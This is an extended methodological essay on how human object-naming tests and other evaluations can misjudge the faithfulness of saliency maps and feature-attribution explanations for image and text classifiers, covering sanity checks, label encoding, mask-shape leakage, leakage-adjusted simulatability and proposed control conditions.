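*Probing Human Visual Strategies Using Interpretability Methods for Artificial Neural Networks* (Alghetaa, Kornblith and Kar, 2024) examines whether people and networks find the same masked images difficult. The researchers masked 200 photographs of objects in ten categories, using various networks and explanation methods and keeping only the pixels that each method ranked highest. Three hundred people identified the objects. The researchers then compared people's accuracy on each image with the network's, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if both rank the images in the same order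 of difficulty and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

The best match was 0.45, for the VGG-16 network with the SmoothGrad method. That is moderate agreement. It may be partly due to chance, since it was the highest of many combinations, but noise in people's answers would have lowered it. Alghetaa and colleagues treat the winning combination as a working hypothesis about the regions people use. But a person and a network can struggle with the same picture for different reasons, or because the object is small.

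VGG-16 is closely related to VGG19, which agreed with people least in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but one used SHAP and the other SmoothGrad, so how human a network seems may depend as much on the explanation method as on the network.

### Several sufficient regions for one decision

Often, any one of several regions in an image is enough to identify the object, and different networks can favour different regions. When we ask whether a person and a network use the same region, we assume that only one would be enough.

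Kelly and colleagues measured this across their 15 classifiers. Their software, ReX, covers parts of a picture in many combinations and uses the results to rank the pixels by their influence on the label. It then uncovers pixels in that order until the original label returns. To compare two of the resulting sets, the researchers used the Dice coefficient,

Dice = 2 × (pixels in both sets) ÷ (pixels in the first set + pixels in the second set),

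which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. They compared the most accurate network from each of five families on photographs that all five had labelled correctly. The average overlap between two networks was between 0.14 and 0.30.

Differences in the sizes of the sets explain part of the low overlap. EVA Giant, a vision transformer with about a billion parameters, needed 5.2% of the picture on average, and Inception V4 needed 22.4%. Their Dice coefficient would be only about 0.38 even if the smaller set always lay inside the larger one, and about 0.08 if the software had placed both at random. The measured value of 0.14 is much closer to the random one. EVA Giant and ConvNext reached only 0.29, although their sets are similar in size. On a photograph of a seashell, two networks gave the same label, but their sets had no pixels in common.

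The study compared only the highest-ranked set from each network, although ReX found more than one for a photograph of a peacock. If a person circles the peacock's head and the software displays part of the tail, the network may be able to identify the bird from either. Low overlap between a person's region and a network's is therefore weak evidence that they need different parts of the image. Even when the overlap is high, the network may have relied on a different region.

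One way to test whether a classifier needs the same parts of an image as people do is to remove the region that people consider important and see how the model's output changes. Dadras, Lin and colleagues did this in *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (October 2026) for labels that describe how a photograph is arranged, such as "diagonal" or "symmetric". For 1,327 pairs of photograph and label, three experts in art or design marked the regions that explained why the label applied. The researchers then replaced the marked region with the photograph's average colour and recorded how far a ResNet-50's raw score for the label fell.

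The classifier's score fell by 2.03 on average for the experts' regions, compared with 0.38 for random regions of the same area and 4.08 for the whole picture. So the experts' regions affected the score far more than their size would explain. But masks from a separate segmentation network, which only partly matched the experts' (a Dice coefficient of 0.60), lowered the score by 2.80. Some of these masks may have had a larger effect because they covered too much. Dadras and colleagues conclude that the regions people select and those that affect the classifier are "related but not interchangeable".

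The study also found that filling in the experts' region pushed the score below the label's threshold in 21% of cases, while filling in the whole picture did so in 76%. So in at least 55% of cases, the label survived when the experts' region was filled in but not when the whole picture was, which means the rest of the picture was enough to support it. Composition labels don't name objects, so the study can't show whether the same holds for objects such as kettles. It does show that a region can matter to a model's decision even when the model can usually reach the same decision without it.

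### Have newer models narrowed the difference?

Newer models are better at using the image information that people can use. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) replaced the outlines of everyday objects with separate dots or short lines and varied how many were visible. Fifty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from 12 categories. When 35% of the pieces were visible, they were right half the time, or about 45% of the time after correcting for guessing.

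Most of the more than 1,000 networks in the study were barely above chance. They did better when the researchers fitted a new final layer to 120 fragmented pictures, so the networks already contained some of the necessary information. On average, though, they still fell short of people. Accuracy depended heavily on the amount of training data, with a correlation of 0.81 between the two, and much less on the network's design. Networks trained on billions of images approached human performance, and OpenAI's GPT-4o came close to it without any fitting.

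That progress doesn't extend to every kind of fragment. *GestaltBench* (November 2026) tests whether models that handle both images and text can combine local cues into a whole. On the same 60 items, GPT-5.5 recognised 18.3%, GLM-5V-Turbo 28.3% and Qwen3.7-Plus 30.0%, while two people averaged 66.7%. On one of the benchmark's 12 task families, however, the best model beat people by 88% to 71%. Only seven people took part altogether, so the human figures are imprecise, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 36 points.

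People and models could also be similarly accurate while using different features. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compares their mistakes on distorted pictures. People's errors were more similar to other people's than to those of almost all the models.

There is less evidence about the opposite mismatch, where a region is enough for the model but not for a person. Kelly and colleagues found the smallest minimal sets in the large, recent networks, at about 5–8% of the picture for the EVA and ConvNext models, compared with 23–25% for the older Inception models. Smaller regions give people less information. But the size partly reflects how well a network handles blanked-out pixels, and the researchers did not test whether people could name anything from the sets. They doubted that such small sets would always make good explanations. In one example, the best networks all misclassified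 a grey fox as a hyena, and none of their minimal sets included the black-striped tail that might have helped a person recognise the fox.

Carter and colleagues tried their method on an early vision transformer and found similarly odd-looking regions, but presented only examples. None of these studies repeated its test on people using regions from a current model. Newer models can recognise more of what people recognise, but it is still unknown whether the regions that are enough for these models are easier for people to recognise than those from older models.

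### When naming is evidence of fidelity

People and networks often use the same parts of an image. Zhang and colleagues found that people had also chosen more than 80% of the top segments for two of the three networks. Kelly and colleagues cite earlier tests in which ReX's minimal sets almost always lay inside or overlapped the outline that people had drawn around the object. *Improving Computer Vision Interpretability* (2024) reports that a person and a model largely relied on the same things to recognise pictures of protests. The person most often named people, flags, posters, signboards and banners, which were also the model's five most important categories. That study had only one coder, and the model worked with named types of object, which made agreement easier. Still, where people and networks use the same parts, a naming test can provide information about fidelity.

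How much it carries depends on two rates, the share of faithful masks from which people can name the object (*a*) and the share of unfaithful masks from which they can (*b*). If a mask is equally likely to be faithful or unfaithful before the test, the probability that it is faithful after someone names the object is

a ÷ (a + b).

If a network mostly uses the parts that people use, people might name the object from 70% of faithful masks and 35% of unfaithful ones, which often miss those parts. (The naming rates in this paragraph are invented.) A correct name then raises the probability that a mask is faithful from 50% to 67%. If the network instead relies on scattered pixels, and an unfaithful method displays sensible pieces of the object, people might name the object from 20% of faithful masks and 60% of unfaithful ones. A correct name then lowers the probability from 50% to 25%.

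The naming rate can't be used to tell whether people and a classifier need the same parts of an image. That requires running the model with regions kept and removed, as Dadras and colleagues did. Once such tests show that people and a particular network need much the same parts of a certain kind of picture, naming could be a reasonable quick check on more pictures of that kind.

Naming can also be defended on grounds other than fidelity, because an explanation is for a person, and 51 scattered pixels are of little use to anyone, however accurately they reflect the model. One response is to change the model instead of the explanation. Carter and colleagues found that sufficient regions grew when they averaged the outputs of several networks or randomly dropped a fifth of the pixels during training and testing. People had done better with larger sets of pixels, so these regions may be easier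 to read, although the team did not test that.

But a mask can be readable without revealing the object. If the explanation for "traffic light" shows only sky, a person can't name the object from it, but can see that sky was enough for the network to give that label, which is a good reason not to trust the network at a junction.

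## Can an explanation reveal the answer without showing how the model reached it?

An explanation can make the object obvious while containing almost no information about the network that labelled it. Some explanation methods redraw the object regardless of what the network has learned. Others reveal the label by which region they show.

### Maps that survive random weights

An edge detector is simple software that marks sharp changes in brightness. Without using a classifier, it turns a photograph of a bird into something like a line drawing, from which most people could name the bird. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that several popular explanation methods produce pictures strikingly similar to an edge detector's output. They proposed two tests of whether a saliency map depends on the network at all.

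The first test compared two maps for the same picture, one computed with a network's trained weights and the other after replacing those weights with random numbers. The replacement began with the layer closest to the output and worked back until no learned weights remained. The second test used a new network, trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new pictures. If a method produces the same map for it as for a properly trained network, the map can't show anything about how pictures relate to labels.

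They used Inception v3 on ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing. The table gives the results of the first test.

| Method | How it makes the map | After randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the score | The map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Draws a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer | The map changes |
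| Gradient × input | Multiplies the gradient by the pixel values | The object stays visible, but the signs change |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients between a blank image and the picture, then multiplies by the pixel values | The object stays visible, but the signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Computes the gradient but discards negative values at each layer | The map hardly changes |
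| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM | The map hardly changes |

For gradient × input and integrated gradients, the result depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the label. With signs, the rank correlation between the original and new maps falls to zero almost as soon as the top layers are randomized. Without them, the maps remain similar, and the bird is still visible after several blocks of layers are randomized. The maps stay similar because of the multiplication by the input. In a picture of a white 7 on black, the background pixels are zero, so the product is zero there, and a person could name the digit from the input's shape even if the gradient were pure noise.

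The test with shuffled labels gave similar results. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant, even though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the picture

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains why this happens. A convolutional network applies many filters, which are grids of weights, to each small patch of the image. For each filter, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values, adds up the results and replaces any negative total with zero. To compute a gradient, the software works backwards from the label's score and skips the filters whose output was zero. Guided backpropagation also discards every negative value along the way.

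Suppose a patch has two pixels, one bright and one black, written (1, 0), and there are four filters: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only (1, 1) and (1, −1) give a positive total on this patch, so only they take part. Adding them with a weight of 1 each gives (2, 0), the patch at twice the brightness, but weights of 1 and −1 give (0, 2), in which the bright and black pixels have swapped places.

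The same thing happens with a large number of random filters. Let *y* be the patch and *w* a filter whose weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *c*. Averaging over all filters, with those that the patch doesn't activate counted as zero, gives

E[*w* · 1(*w*·*y* > 0)] = (*c* / √(2π)) × *y* / ‖*y*‖,

which is the patch itself apart from its contrast. Guided backpropagation combines the active filters using only positive weights, so they add up to the patch. The plain gradient combines them with positive and negative weights in equal measure, so the patch cancels out and leaves noise. Nothing in this argument depends on the label.

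In an untrained network with one convolutional layer of 256 filters, guided backpropagation reproduced a recognisable cat, while the plain gradient gave noise. Small filters help because each patch contains few numbers to recover. A fully connected network with 70,000 units did worse than a convolutional one with 64 filters.

Nie and colleagues also tested a trained VGG-16. They altered a photograph of a panda too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the network label it "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a lot, while the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same. A volunteer who saw the guided backpropagation map would presumably still say "panda" and score a point for the true label, although the map was supposed to explain why the network chose "busby".

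This fits the earlier naming studies. Biessmann and Refiano's participants did best with guided backpropagation, but the crowd workers in the *Grad-CAM* test couldn't tell which of two objects a guided backpropagation map was for.

These maps do depend partly on the network, however. In an untrained VGG-16, guided backpropagation reproduced every fine detail of the picture, but in a trained one much of the background disappeared because the convolutional layers had filtered it out. The map therefore gives some information about which patches get through the network's filters, but very little about why the network chose one label over another.

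### Disputes about the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of pictures had biased the results. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, and most ImageNet photographs show one object near the centre. The correct map for a trained network should highlight that object, but a random network may also respond to it because nothing else is there. We can then learn little about the method from the similarity of the two networks' maps.

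They designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from an untrained network's. In one task, two small photographs appeared side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. After a network was trained on this task, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient produced maps that highlighted only the espresso. Without that training, the maps highlighted both photographs. The evidence consists of example maps, but it shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. This result is compatible with the account by Nie and colleagues if the filters learned to suppress the irrelevant photograph. It doesn't show that the map would change if the same network gave a different label.

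Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to ranking methods by how much their maps change when a network's layers are randomised. A method that returned random noise would score very well, because two noise images do not resemble each other. Gradients are noisy, which may partly explain their high scores. Randomising a layer may also leave the network's behaviour largely intact, in which case a faithful map should barely change. When the researchers randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 labels still correlated with the original ones, because connections that skip the layer carried much of the information past it.

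They also ran an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing the 30 highest-rated regions of each with a blurred copy. Blurring the regions chosen by guided backpropagation harmed the classifier's performance substantially more than blurring those chosen by the plain gradient or integrated gradients. The test may have favoured guided backpropagation, which tends to highlight the edges and texture that blurring removes. Still, the gap is a good reason to treat randomisation as a pass-or-fail check, as Binder and colleagues do. A map that fails the check can still be useful. Guided Grad-CAM failed, yet the same crowd workers did better than chance with it, presumably because one of its two components does depend on the label.

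The check is still used; *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a vision transformer and reports low similarity after randomisation. Passing the check shows that the map depends on the network, but even a map that depends heavily on the network can reveal the label in a way unrelated to how the network reached it.

### When the choice of region gives the label away

Suppose a program has to explain a cat-or-dog classifier by showing one quarter of each photograph. It shows the top-left quarter whenever the label is "cat" and the bottom-right quarter whenever it is "dog". Both quarters contain only bare wall, but anyone who has worked out the pattern can give the label every time.

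Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, call this encoding and define it precisely. Let *v* be the region shown and *a* its content. An explanation encodes the label if, for some explanations that actually occur,

P(label | *v* contains *a*, and the method chose *v*) ≠ P(label | *v* contains *a*).

If cats and dogs are equally common, seeing bare wall in the top-left corner leaves the probability of "cat" at 50%. Learning that the program chose to show that corner raises it to 100%. Because the two probabilities differ, the explanation encodes the answer. If a method always shows the same corner, its choice adds no information and the two probabilities are equal.

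Training can produce such a code without anyone designing it. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) examined methods that train two networks together. A selector picks the pixels to show, and a predictor labels the image from those pixels alone. Training rewards the pair for correct labels, and a code is an easy way to get them. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and there are ten digits, so the position of a single pixel can encode the digit.

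To detect this, they introduced EVAL-X, which trains a separate predictor on randomly masked pictures. This predictor isn't trained on the selector's choices, so it can't learn the code. They also built REAL-X, an explanation method whose predictor is trained the same way, and BASE-X, a comparison version that trains the selector and predictor jointly. The table shows how accurately the digit could be identified from the selected pixels. L2X and INVASE are earlier methods that also use joint training, and L2X selected one pixel per picture.

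| Method | With its own predictor | With EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's 11.4% is close to the 10% expected from guessing, so nearly all of its apparent success came from the code. On chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy similarly fell from 75.0% to 54.0%. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the visible regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X came first almost every time, with an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57.

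People are a reasonable safeguard against this kind of code, because a lone pixel or a piece of wall means nothing to someone who hasn't learned the pattern. A naming test would correctly give L2X's pixels a low score. The test is much less useful when the visible region does show the object.

### A recognisable dog that hides the reason

Puli and colleagues built such a case from photographs of cats and dogs. Each image had four quarters, with a colour on the left and two animals on the right, one above the other. The upper animal determined the label if the colour was blue, and the lower one did if it was red. An explanation that shows only the animal that determined the label always reveals the right answer, and a person could easily name it. But it hides the colour, so nobody could tell from the explanation why that animal determined the label.

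This also meets the definition of encoding. If the colours and animals are equally common and independent, a dog in the upper position means there is a 75% probability that the label is "dog", because the label might depend on the lower animal instead. Knowing that the method chose to show the upper animal raises the probability to 100%.

They scored five explanations of this task. EVAL-X here gives the average logarithm of the probability assigned to the right label, so higher is better and −0.69 is what 50–50 guessing would earn. STRIPE-X, their own measure, subtracts a penalty:

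STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (information that the choice of region adds about the label, given its content).

They set α to 20.

| What the explanation shows | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the animal that counts | No | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower animal | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the animal that counts | Yes | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The quarter that best suggests the right label | Yes | −0.41 | −1.30 |
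| A quarter whose position signals the label | Yes | −0.69 | −5.95 |

EVAL-X ranks the complete explanation first but places two encoding explanations above the one that always shows the lower animal. STRIPE-X scores all three encoding explanations below −0.69 and the other two above it. Some readers might still prefer to see the animal that counted rather than a fixed one that is irrelevant half the time. STRIPE-X's ranking reflects a judgement that hiding the colour's role is worse.

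When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one quarter of the image, it showed only the animal that determined the label, for every image in the dataset. So REAL-X still encoded the answer, although Jethani and colleagues had designed it to prevent encoding, and it did so in a form that would score well on a naming test.

### The shape of the mask

A mask's outline can reveal the label even if its contents are blank. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured this in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, using the tiny photographs in CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, as black-and-white patterns with no picture content. With masks from one version of integrated gradients, the network identified the class almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full photographs.

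They describe the effect with an identity from information theory. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the masked image, then

I(C; x′) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′),

where I measures shared information. The term on the left is what a newly trained classifier can exploit. The first term on the right is the contribution of the visible pixels, which researchers want to measure, and the second is the contribution of the mask's shape. The last would offset the second, but it vanishes if the mask is plain to see in the image, as it is when a flat colour fills the hidden area.

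This supports the suspicion that the positions of Carter's selected pixels, as well as their colours, helped newly trained networks to classify them. It also affects the common "remove and retrain" test, which hides the important pixels and trains a new network on the rest, because the new network can learn the class from the shape of the hole. Networks can sometimes use that shape without retraining. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) reports that, for classes with a distinctive shape, such as sunglasses and obelisks, blacking out an object along its outline reduced accuracy much less than a masking method that conceals the outline.

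Rong and colleagues proposed disguising the hole by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which made test results more consistent. Rankings of eight explanation methods had shown no correlation (−0.01) between tests that removed the most important pixels first and tests that removed the least important first. With the new filler, the correlation rose to 0.61. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses their procedure, called ROAD, for this reason. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that blurring a map usually improved its ROAD score. Blurring can't add information about the model, so the shape of the mask evidently still affects the score.

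These experiments used networks, but people are also good at recognizing objects by their shape. If a mask follows the outline of a kettle, a volunteer may name the kettle from its silhouette. Measuring how much the contents helped would require a test that shows the outline without them.

### Guessing a film review's verdict from ten words

Researchers working with text have also treated people's success at a task as evidence that an explanation helps them understand a model. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method called L2X and used it to pick ten words from each of 500 film reviews that a model had classified as positive or negative. People who saw only those words agreed with the model on 84.4% of the reviews. The researchers compare this with an accuracy of 83.3% for people reading whole reviews, and conclude that the words can help people understand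 the model's behaviour.

The standard correction for guessing between two possible verdicts lowers 84.4% to about 69%. The 84.4% also leaves out reviews on which people could not decide, and such omissions can change how methods rank. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) reports a similar study in which 30 students judged 50 reviews from ten words each. Excluding neutral answers, they were right 84.1% of the time with LIME and 83.0% with L2X, but they found 19.2% of LIME's selections neutral and only 12.2% of L2X's. Counting each neutral answer as half correct gives roughly 78% for LIME and 79% for L2X, which reverses their order. The study's own method, AIM, stays ahead at about 87%.

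That study used only reviews that the model had classified correctly, so the true and predicted labels always matched. A student who understood the review but learned nothing about the model would therefore get full marks.

Ten words can also lead readers to the right verdict through a reason the model didn't use. Puli and colleagues give the example of the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." A model may call it negative because of "not great", which describes the film. An explanation that shows "terrible" instead would lead readers to the same verdict even more readily, since that word usually signals a bad review.

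They found a related fault in explanations by Llama 3, a language model. Each review used one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film, and some ended by telling the reader to swap the two. They asked Llama 3 for the review's sentiment and all the words it based its answer on. In over 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective that was. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, below the −0.69 threshold.

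### Scoring the leaks separately

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a measure for explanations in ordinary language. An observer predicts the model's output once from the input alone and once from the input with the explanation. The gain in accuracy is the explanation's apparent value. An explanation leaks if the observer can predict the output from it without seeing the input. The measure calculates the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then averages the two gains with equal weight.

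Suppose an observer predicts a model's verdicts on 100 reviews, and 80 of the explanations leak. (The numbers are invented.)

| Explanations | Correct from the input alone | Correct with the explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 that leak | 48 (60%) | 76 (95%) | +35 points |
| 20 that don't | 12 (60%) | 11 (55%) | −5 points |
| All 100 | 60 (60%) | 87 (87%) | +27 points |

The unadjusted gain is 27 points, but the leakage-adjusted score is (35 − 5)/2 = 15. Even that looks better than it should, since the explanations did slight harm when they didn't give the answer away. The two gains are more informative than their average. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) adds that very frequent leakage can make the adjustment unreliable. If only two of the 100 explanations did not leak, half the score would depend on two reviews, and one changed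 answer would move it by 25 points.

A leak isn't necessarily a fault, because an accurate explanation of "kettle" may well show a kettle. Participants in a naming test scored against the model's label do almost the same thing as predicting the output from the explanation alone, so in this scheme a correct name only determines which group the explanation belongs to. The explanation's value depends on how much better the observer predicts the model's output with it than without it, which a naming test doesn't measure.

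## What controls would separate the explanation's contribution from guessing?

A naming score means little until we know how people would have scored if shown something other than the explanation. A control changes what participants see but keeps the photographs, answer options and instructions the same. If people score as well with the control, whatever it left out can't be the reason for their success.

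### Controls that use one mask

The easiest control to run shows people the four answer options without the picture. A score above the nominal 25% would mean that the options contain clues to the answer, or that people's favourite answers happen to be correct, as in Goldiamond and Hawkins's blank trials. Researchers use the same check on AI models. In *Bridging Perception and Language* (2025), models chose which of two sentences described the experience of looking at an image, then repeated the task with a blank image.

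Another control fills the mask's outline with flat grey to measure how much the silhouette reveals about the object. The outline should stay in its original place in the frame, because position can also be a clue.

A control mask shows a different piece of the same kettle, with the same area and number of connected pieces as the explanation's mask. One way to make one is to move the explanation's mask to a random place on the object and reject placements that overlap heavily with the original. This tests whether people could name the kettle from any piece of that size. The random pixels in Lu and colleagues' study don't qualify, because they matched Grad-CAM only in area. Prabhakaran and colleagues report no control mask, so their high naming rates don't show how much the choice of region helped people.

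Researchers can also hide the explanation's region and show the rest of the photograph. This tests whether the region is essential for recognising the object. If the mask reveals 5% of the picture, nearly everyone can name the object from the other 95%. The result is more useful when researchers also run the classifier on the same picture. If hiding the spout and handle makes the model drop the label "kettle" while people still name it easily, the region matters to the model in a way that people's naming can't show.

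### Masks for other labels and other models

An explanation method may pick out the most recognisable part of an object whichever label it is explaining. To check, researchers can use it to explain a different label on the same photograph, such as "teapot", and count how often people still answer "kettle". If they do so as often as with the explanation for "kettle", they are learning about the object from the mask, but not about the label.

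In *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, Xie, Li and colleagues chose pairs of labels that a ResNet-50 often confuses, such as "violin" and "cello", and photographs for which both were among its top labels. Participants saw a heatmap for each label and had to match the heatmaps to the labels, after practising on other photographs with the same pair. Both heatmaps came from the same photograph, so recognising the object was not enough to match them.

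*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) describes a pilot in which 33 people saw four explanations of a bird photograph, one for each candidate species, and tried to pick the one for the true species. With the paper's own classifier, which compares parts of a bird with the same parts of example birds, they picked the true species in 43.4% of 99 trials and the species the model had predicted in 51.5%. These percentages can differ only because of photographs the model got wrong, so on those photographs people chose the model's answer more often than the true one. A test scored only against the true label would count choosing the model's wrong answer as a failure.

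In the next control, researchers apply the same method to a second classifier that also labels the photograph "kettle", and show people a mask of the same size. This tests whether people's success depends on anything specific to the first model. The two masks will often look different, since Kelly and colleagues found little overlap between the minimal sets from networks that agreed on the label.

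The last control generates the explanation from a copy of the model with random weights. If people can still name the kettle, the method is largely redrawing the photograph, as guided backpropagation does. The control is less useful for LIME, which would pick more or less arbitrary patches if the network were untrained, giving just another random mask. An even easier alternative is to use an edge detector to find the patch with the most edges, then test whether people can name the object from it as well as from the explanation.

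### Subtracting the scores

Suppose a test with four options gives the following results. (All the numbers are invented.)

| What people see | Correct | Gain over the row above | What the gain measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options only | 27% | – | – |
| Outline of the mask | 31% | 4 points | The mask's shape |
| Control mask | 64% | 33 points | Seeing a piece of the object |
| Another model's mask | 74% | 10 points | A choice of region that another model would also provide |
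| The explanation | 76% | 2 points | This particular model |

The 76% is 51 points above the 25% expected from guessing, but 39 of those points come from seeing any piece of a kettle. The choice of region adds the other 12 (76 − 64), and 10 of those also appear with another model's mask. That leaves 2 points specific to the model that the explanation is supposed to describe. Comparing the 76% only with guessing would attribute all 51 points to the explanation.

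The points are a convenient summary, but they don't strictly separate the causes, because gaining 10 points is harder from 85% than from 50%, and the outline might help more in combination with the contents than alone. These problems least affect the comparison between the explanation and the other model's mask, because the two differ only in which model produced them.

Even so, a gap of 2 points doesn't show that the explanation is wrong. If both models rely on the spout and handle, faithful masks for the two will look alike and people will do equally well with them. To rule this out, researchers need two models known to rely on different features for the same label.

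### Same label, different reasons

Researchers can plant a cue so that two models give the same label for different reasons. They train one model on ordinary photographs and the other on photographs in which every kettle, and nothing else, carries a small, meaningless watermark. They then show both models the same photograph of a watermarked kettle, and both label it "kettle". A faithful mask should show part of the kettle for the first model and the watermark for the second. People should be able to name the object from the piece of kettle but not from the watermark. If people name it correctly 76% of the time with one model's masks and 75% with the other's, naming accuracy does not measure what decided the label.

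Planting a cue doesn't guarantee that the model will use it, since the model might learn to recognise kettles without it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) addresses this by reassigning some of the training labels so that the pictures' original content no longer predicts them well. The model then needs the watermark to reach high accuracy.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured reliance directly. They took pictures without the cue that the model did not assign to the cue's class, added the cue, and counted how many switched to that class:

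reliance score = pictures that switch to the cue's class ÷ all pictures tested.

They called a model "spurious" if the score was above 0.85 and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for every class and every cue they tried, including a small text tag.

They then made saliency maps for both kinds of model on pictures that carried the tag, and compared each map with an ideal one that marks only the tag. The table gives the results for a dog-breed classifier, on a scale where identical maps score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0.

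| Method | Model that relies on the tag | Model that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps resembled the ideal almost as closely when the model ignored the tag as when it relied on it. With the plain gradient, they were closer to the ideal when the model ignored the tag. On X-rays of hands the difference was larger, at 0.67 against 0.46 for integrated gradients. But in the dog-breed task, people would see much the same thing in masks made from either model's maps.

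The team also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5. People who didn't know about the possible cues gave the spurious model a median of 4 with no explanation and 3 with each of three kinds of explanation, which is an improvement but not a rejection. Among those who did know, only TCAV, which measures how strongly a model responds to a concept that the user specifies, brought the median down to 2. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which also compares explanations of spurious and normal models but uses a different measure, is more optimistic and argues that some methods may reveal a cue that the user doesn't know about.

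### Can people tell which cue a model used?

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced TCAV, includes a planted-cue experiment with saliency maps. The researchers collected pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and printed a one-word caption on each. They trained four networks, varying how often a random word replaced the correct one. They then tested each network on pictures without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, it was relying on the picture.

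Fifty crowd workers then looked at saliency maps for one of two networks and rated how important the picture and the caption were to that network. They correctly rated the more important one higher 52% of the time, when chance would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. For cabs, both networks relied mainly on the picture, but people thought the caption mattered more to one of them.

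A naming test could not have detected this problem. People can name the object at least as well from a mask that shows the word "cab" as from one that shows the cab, so they would have scored highly with either. A planted cue works as a control in a naming test only if it means nothing to the participants.

The maps themselves may be partly responsible for results like these. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs with three sets of photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first set, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The networks trained on the first set learned to use the watermark. They scored a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat 92% of the time when the watermark kept its usual pattern, but 79% of the time when it was equally common on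 both animals.

Five explanation methods then produced maps for the same test photographs with and without the watermark. When the watermark was present, the maps gave its area roughly twice the average importance, whichever network they were for. The watermark's presence explained 42% to 72% of the variation in this measure, depending on the method and the networks compared. Whether the watermark had been useful or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%.

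Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect what stands out in a picture. But a watermark can affect a network's output without being a useful clue. The networks that had never seen the watermark in training did slightly worse when half the test pictures carried it (87% against 90%), so their maps should have given it some importance too. The researchers also ignored whether each pixel counted for or against a label, and including that information might have separated the networks better. Still, someone looking at such unsigned maps would struggle to tell which network had learned to treat the watermark as a sign of a dog.

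Studies of explanations also need a baseline in which people see the model's outputs without any explanation, because users can learn a lot from the outputs alone. Sixt and colleagues used pictures of animals whose leg position, colour and block shape were informative about the class, while background and posture were unrelated to it. Changing the leg position flipped the classifier's prediction in 41.7% of cases, compared with 7.1% for colour and 2.6% for background. Participants judged whether each of the five attributes was relevant, so guessing would be right half the time. They were right 84.5% of the time with counterfactuals, which are generated pictures showing how an animal would have to change to alter the prediction, and 32.2% of the time with highlighted "concepts" that software had found inside the network. With the baseline, a grid of ordinary pictures sorted by the classifier's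 score, they were right 80.8% of the time, which was not significantly different from the result with counterfactuals.

### Collecting and scoring the answers

When people name objects in their own words, researchers need to decide what counts as correct before they see the answers. "Teakettle" should count as "kettle", but "kitchen appliance" names only a broader category. Researchers should report exact names and synonyms separately from correct broader categories, and score each answer against both the true label and the predicted label. Markers should not know which mask a participant saw. The options-only control also has a free-naming version, in which participants guess what an unseen picture shows. Marking those guesses by the same rules gives the guess rate for each level of strictness.

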